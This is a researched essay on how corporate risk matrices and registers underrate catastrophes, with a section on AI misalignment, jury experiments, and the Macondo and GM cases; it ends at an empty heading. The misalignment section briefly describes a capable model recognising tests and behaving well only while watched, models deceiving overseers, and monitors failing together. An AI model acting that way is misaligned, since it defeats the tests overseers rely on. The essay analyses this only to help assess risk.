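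Cox's result concerns unreliable rankings in general, though it is sometimes taken to mean that matrices neglect catastrophes. In the example above, the matrix rates rare, severe events too high compared with middling ones. Krisper describes a similar case, originally from Cox and colleagues, that uses a US military safety standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The standard's matrix would arguably rate the small leak "medium" and the large one "high", even though the small leak releases 52.5 pounds a week. The catastrophe in the earlier example scored low for a different reason. The company multiplied the ratings, and it put every yearly chance below 1% in one likelihood band and every loss above $1 billion in one impact band.

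Another of Cox's results bears more directly on catastrophes. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains three conditions that a sensibly coloured matrix should satisfy:

- Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- A small rise in both likelihood and impact never takes a risk straight from green to red.
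- Risks of equal size get the same colour, at least at the red and green extremes.

Cox proved that a matrix can satisfy all three conditions only if every cell in the lowest likelihood row is green and no cell in the row above it is red. The lowest row includes probabilities close to zero, at which even the worst outcome has a tiny expected loss. If the designer colours the "rare and extreme" cell red, some negligible risks will rank above substantial ones.

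The theorem assumes that impact has a maximum. If the top band has no upper limit, the same cell also includes risks larger than many in the red cells, so coloring it green breaks the first condition too. The company could divide the cell into narrower ones or break the rule deliberately. The information company Wolters Kluwer suggests making the worst severity category the top priority regardless of likelihood. The military standard in Krisper's example comes close to this, rating a catastrophic event "high" when its chance is "remote" and "medium" when it is "improbable".

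### Rankings that depend on the choice of scale

Two companies with identical beliefs about a pair of risks may rank them differently if one gives worse risks higher scores and the other gives them lower scores. The Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises a study by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and J. Eric Bickel of 30 oil and gas papers that recommended and demonstrated risk matrices. In 25 of the papers, a higher number meant a worse risk, while in the other five a lower number did.

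A rare catastrophe's rank can depend on whether the company uses high or low numbers for the worst risks. Suppose high numbers are bad on five-point scales, and a rare catastrophe has likelihood 1 and impact 5, while a milder harm has likelihood 2 and impact 3. They score 5 and 6, so the milder harm ranks as worse. If the company reverses both scales, so that 1 becomes 5 and 2 becomes 4, the scores become 5 × 1 = 5 and 4 × 3 = 12. Low numbers are now bad, so the catastrophe ranks as worse. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that Bratvold gave a drilling example in which "severe losses" ranked ahead of a blowout until he reversed the scale.

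Only some pairs of risks switch order, and none do if the company adds the ratings instead of multiplying them. Reversing two 5-point scales turns any sum *s* into 12 − *s*, so the risks keep the same ranking.

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also varied the width of the bands. In their example, changing the width changed the ranking, except when higher consequence scores meant worse consequences. The ranking can still change in other registers that score consequences this way. If the AI developer replaced Curtis and Carey's likelihood bands with the tenfold bands from the previous table, and changed nothing else, the catastrophe's score would rise from 1 × 5 = 5 to 3 × 5 = 15, and it would rank above the complaint.

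Scores also depend on where the top impact band starts. The Journal of Petroleum Technology's summary describes a matrix whose top band starts at $20 million, so a loss just above that gets the same rating as a loss of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost in the Macondo blowout. At Fleming College in Canada, the top financial band starts at $3.5 million. On the college's scales, the catastrophe would still score 5, but the $5 million complaint would score 4 × 5 = 20. A college has little reason to distinguish between losses that would all be disastrous for it, but an AI developer that copied the template would give the complaint and the catastrophe the same impact rating, even though it could survive the complaint easily.

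### How a catastrophe can score 15

A matrix can still rank a catastrophe high if assessors don't think it is rare. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample risk register for an AI developer as an illustration, so it doesn't show how any company actually scores these risks.

| Risk in the sample register | Rating |
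|---|---|
| Outsiders use the model for a catastrophic cyberattack | 15 |
| A state steals the model's weights | 15 |
| The model helps someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 15 |
| Tests fail to detect a dangerous capability | 10 |
| Staff misuse an unreleased model | 8 |

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Gomez and colleagues give only the final ratings, but when likelihood and impact are each rated from 1 to 5 and multiplied, a score of 15 has to come from a 3 and a 5. If the 5 is for impact, the assessors gave likelihood the middle rating, which on Curtis and Carey's scale means once in 25 to 50 years, or a 2% to 4% chance each year. If they had rated likelihood "rare", a 1, all three catastrophes would have scored 5 and ranked last.

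The ranking therefore depends heavily on a likelihood estimate that is hard to check. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that experts who know the matrix may, consciously or not, choose estimates that lower the apparent risk and attract less scrutiny from managers. An assessor who doubts that a catastrophe is possible can keep it from reaching the board by rating its likelihood 1, without having to argue for leaving it out of the register.

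Splitting an entry has the same effect. If a model could cause a catastrophe in five independent ways, each with a yearly chance of 0.5%, five separate entries would each score 1 × 5 = 5. A single entry would have a combined chance of about 2.5% a year, or once in 40 years, which raises the likelihood rating to 3 and the score to 15. The UK Ministry of Defence calls this "accident splitting" and adds that a matrix, which treats issues one at a time, does not show the total risk. A developer with a very detailed register could therefore look safer than one with a short register, even if the dangers were identical.

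### Why misalignment resists a single row

The sample register in Gomez and colleagues has no row for misalignment. Such a row would be harder to fill in than one for weapons or theft, and the first difficulty is defining the event. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control over AI as separate risks. A sudden loss might have a date, so a yearly probability at least makes sense. If people gradually hand over decisions to AI systems, there may be no single year in which the loss happened.

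The outcomes of misalignment also vary enormously, from a model that misreports its work on a coding task to one that causes mass deaths. Curtis and Carey tell assessors to rate the worst consequence they anticipate, which would put misalignment in the top impact band. If its likelihood were rated 1, the score would be 5. An assessor who instead rated a typical incident might give misalignment a 5 for likelihood and a 1 for impact, which produces the same score even though the two cases would require very different safeguards.

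Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a frequency. Wolters Kluwer notes that a scale based on history gives an event the lowest possible score if it has never occurred. But the absence of past events is weak evidence that the likelihood is low. If a catastrophe had a constant 26% chance of happening each year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in ten years. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be consistent with a likelihood rating of 1, 2, 3 or 4 on Curtis and Carey's scale.

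The chance of a catastrophe isn't constant either, because each new model may have different abilities and tendencies. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major models are released roughly 110 days apart, so a register the board reviews once a year could be three models out of date. They also expect assurance about a model's behaviour to become outdated quickly as people find new ways around its safeguards. They expect reviews of access controls or board oversight to stay valid for longer.

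Residual risk raises another difficulty, because safeguards can fail together. Suppose a misaligned model attempts something catastrophic once a year, and each of three safeguards has a 10% chance of failing to stop it. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If one flaw defeats all three, perhaps because every monitor is a copy of the same model, the chance is 10%. On Curtis and Carey's scales, the score would be 5 in the first case and 20 in the second. Chin draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small failures interact in complex systems and lead to a catastrophe that nobody foresaw. Chin considers traditional risk management suitable for dangers with a direct path from cause to harm, and for other dangers recommends methods that examine the whole system.

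A misaligned model might also distort the tests that assessors rely on. Unlike a fuel leak, a capable model could recognise a test and behave well until it ends. Suppose assessors think a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and their test catches 90% of such models and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 1%. But if misaligned models usually recognise the test, so that it catches only 10% of them, the chance after a pass is still about 9%. The assessors see a pass in both cases, so to choose the right likelihood for the register, they would need to know how often a misaligned model can fool the test, which is part of what they are trying to find out.

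Estimates can still be useful despite these problems. Assessors could record a range instead of a single number, and the UK Ministry of Defence suggests showing error bars on the matrix. For misalignment, a realistic range might cover most of the likelihood scale. A board could then see how uncertain the estimate is, which a single score of 5 would hide.

### Matrices as a way to start a discussion

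Defenders of the matrix reply that critics expect too much of it, because managers don't have to treat the score as a decision. Vatanpour and colleagues confirmed Cox's problem but oppose abandoning matrices, because building one can get staff talking about what might go wrong and how well prepared they are. They want the results to inform decisions, not determine them. When Bratvold presented the oil and gas findings, some practitioners also said that matrices were good communication tools. He answered that using them means "we are having the wrong conversation", according to Oil IT Journal.

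A board can also look at rare, severe events separately. In the two-step ranking that Curtis and Carey describe, a company might multiply the ratings, then review the order using other considerations, such as impact alone. That review would move the catastrophe into the top group, although it would tie with every other loss above $1 billion. The UK Ministry of Defence says that a matrix can flag high-consequence issues for closer study but should never be the only technique used to assess them.

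The second look helps only if it covers the whole register. In Curtis and Carey's worked example, a company identifies 60 risks, plots them on a heat map, reports the 12 in the "very high" zone to the board, and then chooses the same 12 for detailed modelling. All 12 are rated at least 3.3 for likelihood, but one, exchange rate fluctuations, is rated only 2.7 for impact. Any rare catastrophe among the 60 would have dropped out before the detailed modelling.

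Neither Curtis and Carey nor Vatanpour and colleagues measure how many boards keep a separate list or how they use it. Cox found little rigorous research on whether risk matrices improve decisions, and according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's summary, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel could find no published study showing that they do. A separate list would at least keep directors aware of a possible catastrophe. But the two lists have no common scale, so they wouldn't help directors decide whether to spend the next $10 million on preventing the catastrophe or the complaint.

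## Experiments, interviews and surveys with jurors, managers and risk staff

A scoring method can rank only the dangers that staff write down, and their willingness to do so depends partly on what they expect a jury, a boss or a colleague to do with the entry. Researchers have studied all three groups, though mostly in carmaking, public administration, banking and engineering rather than in AI.

### How mock jurors treated companies that had analysed a danger

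In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after six people suffered severe burns in a Chevrolet Malibu. The economist W. Kip Viscusi writes in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) that the jury made the award partly because the company had compared the risk of fires with the cost of changing the design. Viscusi wanted to know whether jurors punish a company for making such a comparison, even when the company does it properly.

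The experiment described a fictional carmaker to 489 people who were eligible for jury service. The carmaker had decided against a change to its cars' electrical system that would have cost $40 million, or $400 a vehicle, and prevented an expected ten deaths. Different groups read different accounts of how the company had made this decision. In every version, a court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since fixed the problem in new cars. Participants read standard jury instructions, then said whether they would add punitive damages and how much. A follow-up with 206 people, which Viscusi reported in *Punitive Damages* (2002), added two more accounts of the decision. The table uses figures from Viscusi's *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015).

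| What the company did before leaving the design alone | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; it thought there might be some risk, but not a significant one | 85% | $1 million |
| Weighed the cost against the deaths, at $800,000 a life | Unchanged | $3.5 million |
| Made the same comparison at the road safety regulator's value of $3 million a life | No lower | $10 million |
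| A staff engineer made the comparison, but the company said it never used it | 89% | $3 million |
| Made the comparison, and explained that similar ones had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

The company that used the regulator's figure valued life more highly than the one that used $800,000, yet the median award against it was almost three times as large. Viscusi suggests that jurors started from the company's own figure and felt they had to exceed it.

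The company that did no analysis noted a possible risk, judged it insignificant and put no number on it, much like a company with a vague register entry. A lawyer who saw these results might well advise a client to keep its register equally vague. But the median award against a company that could show its earlier analyses had made its cars safer was also $1 million. The results therefore give companies more reason to avoid recording a danger they intend to accept than one they intend to fix.

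Viscusi's scenarios left out two comparisons that matter for risk registers: a company that found the danger and removed it before anyone died, and a company that kept a vague record while its emails showed that staff knew much more.

The jurors also had some reason to be angry. At $3 million a life, preventing ten deaths is worth $30 million, less than the $40 million cost of the redesign. But Viscusi elsewhere puts the economic estimate from around that time at $7 million a life, which would make preventing ten deaths worth $70 million and justify the redesign. By that measure, a juror who thought the company had valued life too low would have been right, though this doesn't explain why the company that valued life more highly paid more.

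Viscusi's accounts of the results differ slightly. The abstract of the 2000 paper says analysis made punitive awards more frequent, while the 2015 article says it raised only the amounts. If each group had about 100 members, the difference between 85% and 76% could be due to chance. The increase in the amounts is the more consistent finding, but the 2015 article relies on the same two experiments.

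### Whether real juries would do the same

MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a reply to Viscusi, mainly disputes his explanation, which was hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that it was more predictable than it was. Every participant knew that people had died, so hindsight alone can't explain why some accounts led to larger awards than others. MacCoun suggests that people may reject the idea of trading lives for money. If so, a company could improve its calculations without making jurors any less hostile to them.

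MacCoun also argues that such experiments can show that a bias exists, but not how large it is in real trials. Viscusi's participants answered a survey, whereas real jurors hear evidence and argue with each other. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, makes similar criticisms of a wider group of mock-jury studies, largely funded by Exxon, that includes Viscusi's. Some of these studies used a one-page case that strongly favoured the plaintiff. Vidmar's most detailed criticisms concern other experiments in the group, so they don't refute the findings in the table.

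Real punitive awards are also rare. Vidmar reports that Florida, a large state, had about 23 a year between 1989 and 1998, and that slightly over 7% of them, or fewer than two a year, were in product liability cases. A carmaker that banned written risk analysis because of the General Motors verdict would be guarding against a rare and severe loss, but it would make it harder for its engineers to find dangers of the same kind to its customers.

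An AI catastrophe might be an especially hard case for a jury. In a separate set of experiments with almost 500 people, Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that jurors made particularly large errors applying negligence rules when an accident was unlikely but very damaging. A sample of state judges made fewer errors. MacCoun doubts that judges have much of an advantage, and cites a reanalysis of an earlier study by Viscusi and Reid Hastie that found similar hindsight bias in judges and jurors.

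These experiments measure what jurors do, but companies may not respond to it. Viscusi believes US carmakers did respond, by giving up systematic safety analysis after a series of hostile verdicts. The evidence is mostly that Viscusi could find no recent analyses, which is weak because companies rarely publish them.

Viscusi proposes a legal safe harbour under which a company could use its risk analysis in its defence, but a plaintiff could not introduce it separately. To qualify, the company would have to follow federal procedures and use the government's value of life. That might work for a car part with a known failure rate, but it would be much harder to apply to an AI developer, because the main disagreement would be over the probability of the catastrophe, which a standard value of life wouldn't settle.

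### Managers who protect themselves

Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration about "defensive decisions", in which a manager passes over the option that seems best for the organisation and chooses one that offers more personal protection if things go wrong.

The managers said an average of 2.5 of their 10 most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. Of the 950 managers, 80% reported at least one such decision, and 17% said at least half of theirs were defensive. The true figures may be higher, because each manager had to forward the invitation to the level below, and those who feared what their subordinates would report could have chosen not to.

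Most of these managers did not see legal consequences as an important cause. Of the 298 relevant examples the researchers collected, 35% involved avoiding conflict, usually with colleagues or subordinates, and 19% involved giving in to pressure from superiors. In one, a manager expected that keeping a senior colleague on the team would severely harm its work, but did so to avoid a confrontation. Parts of the team's service then stalled for 16 months. In medicine, by contrast, the researchers describe litigation as the most severe consequence doctors fear, and they cite a survey in which 93% of US doctors reported practising defensively, for example by ordering unnecessary scans.

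This complicates the idea that registers drift towards legal protection. Power's theory covers all kinds of blame, and most of the blame these managers feared came from colleagues. If staff at an AI developer behave similarly, a team might soften an entry on misalignment to avoid embarrassing the colleagues about to release the model, even if no lawyer was involved. The register would then understate the catastrophic risk and also fail to show the company's legal exposure accurately.

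Defensive decisions aren't always cautious. The researchers give the example of a manager who thinks an investment is overpriced but buys it because everyone else is buying. Similarly, an executive at an AI developer might think a model needs another month of testing but approve its release because competitors have released theirs. If the model caused harm, the executive could say the whole industry had judged the risk acceptable.

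The survey also leaves out a type of decision that matters for catastrophic harm. It asked managers when they had failed to do what was best for the organisation, so a manager who sincerely did what was best for it, at great risk to the public, would have reported no defensive decision.

Managers made fewer defensive decisions in teams that responded to failure by looking for causes instead of culprits (correlation −0.31), and slightly fewer if they often raised problems with their superiors (−0.15). The full model explained only about 13% of the variation in defensive decisions, and a survey can't show whether these behaviors affect defensive decisions or the other way around.

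Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with uncertainty*, tested the cause directly by giving scenarios to 315 managers in a large organisation. They varied psychological safety (the shared belief that people can admit mistakes and raise problems without punishment) and whether the leader was authentic. Managers made more defensive choices when both were low. An authentic leader made up for a lack of psychological safety, but made no further difference when the team already had it. Because the situations were imaginary, the effect on real decisions could be smaller or larger.

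### Accountability for the method or for the result

A company can hold its risk staff accountable for how they reach an estimate (process accountability) or for whether the estimate turns out right (outcome accountability). *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) credits this distinction to Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock. Risk registers rely heavily on process accountability. An auditor can check that an entry has an owner, a score and a review date. But if a catastrophe has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, the auditor will almost certainly not learn during their career whether the estimate was accurate.

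Process accountability seems to help most with simple judgements. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgements from several clues. Process accountability produced better judgements than outcome accountability on relatively simple tasks, but not on more complex tasks where people had to consider the clues in combination.

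Judging misalignment is probably closer to the complex kind. An assessor could follow the procedure, recording a good test result in one box and the model's ability to recognise tests in another, and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Even more discouragingly, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* found that having to justify a judgement made people no more accurate and did not change their approach. It did make them less confident on the trials where they had to give a justification. That might help an overconfident risk committee, but it would not make the committee's estimates more accurate.

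Combining the two kinds of accountability seems to work better. In the 2017 study, forecasters accountable for both process and outcomes predicted more accurately than those accountable for process alone, and shared knowledge more effectively than those accountable for outcomes alone. The forecasters were predicting events in a changing, moderately unpredictable environment where they could eventually find out whether they were right.

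An AI developer can't wait for catastrophes before scoring its forecasters, but it could ask the people who write its risk register to predict events whose outcomes will be known within a few months. They might estimate the chance that the next model passes a particular test of dangerous ability, or that outsiders defeat a safeguard within 30 days of release. Their scores would show whose judgement to trust on such questions, but couldn't confirm an estimate that a catastrophe has a 0.5% chance of happening.

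Near misses are another possible source of feedback. In an investment experiment co-authored by Tetlock, people accountable for their process put less money into investments that had nearly failed than people accountable only for results. If risk staff react the same way, a company that checks only whether anything went wrong may learn too little from its near misses.

The effect of accountability also depends on whom people answer to. *Do the Right Thing* gives the example of an advertising agency where supervisors in the research department favour numbers and those in the creative department favour personal judgement. Asking managers from both departments to justify their decisions can push each towards the approach their own supervisors favour and make agreement harder. At an AI developer, a lawyer and a safety researcher who each had to defend a score might similarly become less willing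 to accept the other's reasons.

### How seven organisations found their serious risks

*Risk Management—the Revealing Hand* (Kaplan and Mikes, 2016) provides the best evidence that a risk department can bring serious dangers into the open. Kaplan and Mikes studied the toymaker LEGO, the Canadian electricity company Hydro One, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and four banks. In all seven, people identified risks face to face. Many organisations instead use a central database or register that prompts managers to submit their own assessments remotely.

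JPL, which manages unmanned space missions, changed its methods after losing two Mars spacecraft in 1999. One disappeared because of a navigation error caused by engineers using English instead of metric units. The laboratory's risk staff had focused on quality-control checklists and missed problems developing inside separate teams. JPL then hired Gentry Lee, a veteran engineer, who asked each project team to start by listing everything that could go wrong and planning for each risk.

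JPL's list resembled an ordinary register, but several things around it were different:

- **Expertise.** The reviewers knew enough engineering to challenge project teams on technical details.
- **Authority.** The risk function influenced whether a project went ahead and made a final recommendation on whether to launch.
- **Reserves.** Projects had spare time and money, so fixing a newly discovered problem did not automatically mean missing a deadline or going over budget.
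- **Confrontation.** Review meetings encouraged open disagreement, because Lee thought that brilliant engineers who had rarely failed were likely to be overconfident.

Hydro One and LEGO gave their chief risk officers much less power. These officers ran discussions among staff from different departments and levels, and left the decisions to managers. Hydro One's risk officer could not veto anything, but held workshops throughout the year, interviewed each senior executive twice a year and led an annual meeting that allocated money according to risk.

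The banks had to balance their risk staff's independence with influence over business decisions. The chief risk officer of Saxon Bank (a pseudonym) complained of inheriting a department "so independent as to be totally irrelevant", which criticised decisions only after the business had made them. The banks therefore used two groups of risk staff. One worked alongside the people making deals and advised them as conditions changed, while the other stayed separate and checked compliance.

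The organisations were also willing to set aside a method that had stopped working. During the 2008 financial crisis, Goldman Sachs saw losses far more often than predicted by its value-at-risk model, which estimates how much a portfolio could lose under fairly normal conditions. The bank stopped relying on the model and instead used daily market valuations of its whole subprime portfolio. A developer whose scoring method ranks a possible extinction event below a customer complaint has a similar reason to distrust the method.

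Hydro One also had a way to compare safety and profit without converting both into money. Its managers rated their willingness to take risks from 1 to 5 for each of several objectives, including safety, the environment, shareholder return and corporate image. At level 1, they would always choose the lower-risk option and would never trade the objective for another. A company that gave public safety a 1 would have committed in advance to refusing some profitable options. Someone would still need to enforce the rating, since a company can record a 1 and still take risks that the rating rules out.

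Kaplan and Mikes chose risk systems that had lasted at least five years and had active support from top management. They did not compare the organisations using these systems with similar ones that lacked these practices, so their cases show what can work but not how often it does. They acknowledge that academic studies have yet to establish whether corporate risk management adds value. They also point out that surveys of risk departments don't show how often those departments stop a high-risk project.

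Other companies may struggle to reproduce this support from top management before a catastrophe, when it could still help prevent one. Lee believed that JPL would never have given him the necessary authority or resources if NASA had not already suffered several disasters.

### What gets lost between the meeting and the register

Risk staff may be franker in meetings than in the register. For the Massachusetts Institute of Technology master's thesis *Risk Management Unveiling and Taming Danger*, Grassin-Drake (2016) interviewed senior risk managers, executives and board members in banking, manufacturing, pharmaceuticals, technology, retailing and education. The managers found risks through "creative challenge", Grassin-Drake's term for open-ended conversations that question established ways of thinking. They then switched to the standard categories, measurements and tracking procedures of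 an audit to assess and report those risks.

The same person often did both. This suggests that Power was right about the paperwork, but that the people who wrote a dull register may still have had a serious discussion. It also suggests that a catastrophic risk could be discussed but left out of the register. For example, a safety researcher might spend an hour describing how a model could deceive its overseers, and a risk officer might then enter "model reliability, likelihood 2, impact 4". Grassin-Drake relied on people's own descriptions of their work, and managers may overstate how much they challenge others.

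Even a clearly described danger may lead to no action. From their studies of man-made disasters, Kaplan and Mikes conclude that decision-makers repeatedly had warning signs. They consider finding the risk a smaller problem than acting on it. Before the losses of the shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*, people with the power to act received ambiguous but crucial information, discussed it and went ahead. A warning always looks clearer after a disaster, as Kaplan and Mikes acknowledge, and organisations receive many that turn out to mean nothing. But if they are right, a better description in the register will achieve little unless the company has decided what evidence would make it stop.

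### Applying these findings to AI developers

The experiments, surveys and case studies all suggest that what happens after someone raises a danger affects whether people can safely be candid. Mock jurors were less harsh towards a company that could show it had acted on similar analyses. Managers reported fewer defensive decisions in teams that looked for causes rather than someone to blame, and the risk staff in Kaplan and Mikes's cases had leaders who supported them. An AI developer that wanted a more candid register would therefore probably gain more from visibly delaying a release because of an entry than from redesigning the form.

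Some of the practices would need to change to suit AI. JPL could review progress on a mission's risks once a year or even less often, because the laws of physics stayed the same and staff knew most of the dangers by the end of the first project meeting. The banks had to monitor some risks hourly. Kaplan and Mikes conclude that how often a risk is reviewed should match how fast it changes. An AI developer would probably need to review risks whenever a model gains a new ability or wider access to other systems, including during training and internal use.

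A harder problem is that most of these organisations were looking for dangers to themselves. JPL's own mission failed if it lost a spacecraft, and a bank lost money if it failed to spot a bad investment. Their leaders therefore had good reason to fund frank discussion of risks. These studies can't show whether the same methods would work for a harm that fell almost entirely on outsiders, particularly if preventing it meant giving up a profitable product.

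## Internal records opened by investigators and courts

An accident or a lawsuit sometimes lets outsiders read what a company wrote for its own staff. These files are the closest substitute for seeing a corporate risk register, because most of the people who wrote them did not expect outsiders to read them.

### The Macondo register

On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out under the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*, killing eleven men and causing the largest offshore oil spill in US history. Lawyers for a presidential commission, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, then read internal documents from the companies involved. According to the commission's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), the well's risk register "did not include safety as an element". It covered only how each problem might affect the schedule and budget.

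In a September 2011 report published by BSEE, the US offshore safety agency, federal investigators found that the Macondo engineers had built their own spreadsheet instead of using BP's recommended risk assessment tool. The spreadsheet listed 23 risks and offered eight categories: health and safety, environmental, reputation, cost, schedule, production, reserves and net present value. The engineers used only cost, schedule and production, and filed a well control problem, the kind of event that later killed 11 people, under "cost".

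The two reports disagree about whether the register had an unused safety category or none at all. By both accounts, none of the entries counted a danger to anyone's life. The engineers also left the reputation category empty, and the list had no category for lawsuits or fines. The register therefore tracked both legal exposure and catastrophic harm poorly. Its main purpose seems to have been to keep the well on time and on budget.

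Filing the risk of a blowout under "cost" hid the deaths, but even a register that counted only money could have ranked it first. BP paid about $533,000 a day for the rig. By mid-2016 it put the total cost of the disaster at $61.6 billion, enough to rent the rig for more than 115,000 days.

The engineers also stopped using the register too early. BP's wells team leader testified that the team used it throughout drilling, but the federal investigators found no risk analysis in it after 20 June 2009, ten months before the blowout. BP's procedures required thorough reviews while a team planned a well, but far fewer once drilling began. The commission's lawyers found that almost every decision that may have contributed to the blowout came during the drilling stage.

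The commission's lawyers list nine decisions that increased the risk even though a safer alternative was available. Seven saved time, and the effect of the other two on time was unclear. One of the nine was BP's decision to skip a test that would have checked the cement at the bottom of the well. By then the well had cost more than $142 million, against a planned $96 million, and was at least 38 days late. Staff almost uniformly denied feeling extra pressure to hurry, and the federal investigators found no explicit statement that anyone had traded safety for money. The lawyers still thought it reasonable to infer that the overruns had influenced decisions, consciously or not.

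BP's rules were better than its register suggests. A company standard from January 2009 required every facility to keep a risk register with a plan of action, and to look for dangers that workers had grown used to. A 2008 internal review had warned that engineers and operating staff in the Gulf did not fully understand the major hazards and so missed warning signs. BP also put safety first on its employees' evaluation forms, but it measured safety mainly by recordable injuries, which are a poor guide to the chance of a blowout.

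Transocean had a much franker record of the same danger. In December 2009, gas entered the pipe above a well on one of its North Sea rigs after the crew had tested a barrier and declared it sound. The company prepared a presentation with the warning that "tested barriers can fail" and a final slide headed "Are we ready?" It gave the presentation on a call that only North Sea crews joined. The company later posted a related advisory on an online system that the *Deepwater Horizon* crew could use, but the commission's lawyers found no sign that anyone on the rig had read it.

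The *Deepwater Horizon* crew ran a similar test on the day of the blowout. It clearly showed oil and gas leaking into the well, but BP's managers on the rig accepted a wrong explanation for the readings, and no company policy required them to consult engineers on shore. A register entry might have helped if it had listed that test result as a reason to stop, along with whom to call.

### The words General Motors told engineers to avoid

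Engineers at General Motors (GM), like those at Macondo, classified a lethal problem as a less serious one. In the mid-2000s, GM's engineers knew that the ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. When it did, the engine lost power and the airbags stopped working. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, reported in 2014 that the engineers had treated the stalling as a matter of customer convenience, partly because they did not realise that it disabled the airbags. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) links the switches to 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

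A carmaker that finds a safety defect must promptly notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. In remarks on the case, NHTSA (2014) described a GM meeting on 17 December 2013 that ended without agreement to report the switch. Someone at the company had asked what the rush was. The group did not meet again until 31 January, when it agreed to do so.

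GM admitted in a consent order with NHTSA that it had broken the law by failing to give notice. It paid $35 million, which Occupational Health & Safety's *GM Paying Record $35 Million Civil Penalty in Ignition Switch Case* (2014) describes as the highest civil penalty to come from an NHTSA recall investigation. That is about $282,000 for each death later linked to the switches, so an internal entry that measured the danger by the regulator's penalty would have made it look small. The penalty was only part of GM's legal exposure. Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA and GM Agree to Resolve Timeliness Claims Related to Ignition Switch* explains that the order left the company open to other civil claims and to prosecution.

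The order also made public training slides, which The News Wheel dates to 2008. They discouraged staff from using words such as "defect", "dangerous" and "safety related". Electronic Design's *GM pays record fine, tried to limit engineers' vocabulary* cites a report that engineers were supposed to write that a part "does not perform to design" instead of calling it defective. According to Justice Counts, the slides also warned against "judgment words", opinions and speculation. Some of the discouraged words, such as "deathtrap" and "rolling sarcophagus", are ones few engineers would use in a report anyway.

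Some of this is good advice. Recording how little force it takes to move the switch is more useful to colleagues than calling the car a deathtrap. But a ban on speculation discourages engineers from guessing what might happen next, which is the most important thing to record in a risk register. The word "defect" also mattered because carmakers must report safety defects to the regulator. An engineer who wrote "does not perform to design" described the same fault without the word most likely to make a colleague ask whether GM had to report it.

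Engineers had misclassified the problem years before 2008, so the slides can't have caused that mistake, but they may have made it harder to correct. Valukas also found that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. In 2007 and 2010, the regulator reviewed data on airbags that had failed to deploy in Cobalts, and both times it decided that it lacked the data to open a formal investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation.

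GM's slides came nine years after the $4.8 billion verdict against the company, which was partly a punishment for a written risk analysis. The slides may have been a response to the verdict, but the dates alone don't prove it.

### Why companies route risk assessments through lawyers

Besides controlling what staff write, as GM tried to do, a company can try to control who reads it by involving a lawyer. Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of evidence. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, a 2025 ruling against the social media company Meta, sets out the main conditions. The client must be seeking legal advice from someone acting as a lawyer, the communication must be confidential, and the client must not have given up the protection. Whoever claims the privilege must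 prove that it applies.

The rule exists because people who can speak freely to a lawyer are more likely to learn that their plan is illegal and drop it. It protects the conversation but not the underlying facts. If a laboratory test shows that a product is dangerous, emailing the result to a lawyer doesn't make it secret.

An ordinary risk register is hard to protect in this way because managers write it to run the business. A company that expects bad news therefore has a reason to let its lawyers commission the assessment, so that the analysis becomes part of a request for legal advice. But sharing a privileged document widely can forfeit the protection, so the engineers and managers who need the details may see only a brief entry in the register, while the full analysis stays with the legal department.

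Business groups defend lawyers' involvement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice argue in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of Meta, that lawyers reviewing a draft can make it more accurate, for example by catching a sentence that presents one employee's speculation as the company's conclusion. They also cite advice from a guide called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell* that an employee who writes "this is negligence" in a note can hand the other side a "smoking gun".

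A court sets the privilege aside if a client has used it to further a crime or fraud. In Washington, D.C., the other side must show probable cause that the client consulted a lawyer for help with a crime or fraud and misused the lawyer's services. D.C. judges also apply this crime-fraud exception to some other serious misconduct. Courts elsewhere may demand more proof. In a separate case against Meta, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) refused to apply the exception to a document because it was written after the alleged crime ended.

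Companies differ in how much they disclose without a court order. BP did not keep its investigation of the Macondo blowout privileged. It published the investigation and gave the presidential commission the supporting documents. Halliburton, which designed and pumped the cement, declined to hand over its management documents. As a result, the public record has far more about BP's internal failings than about Halliburton's.

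### Meta's lawyers and its research on teenagers

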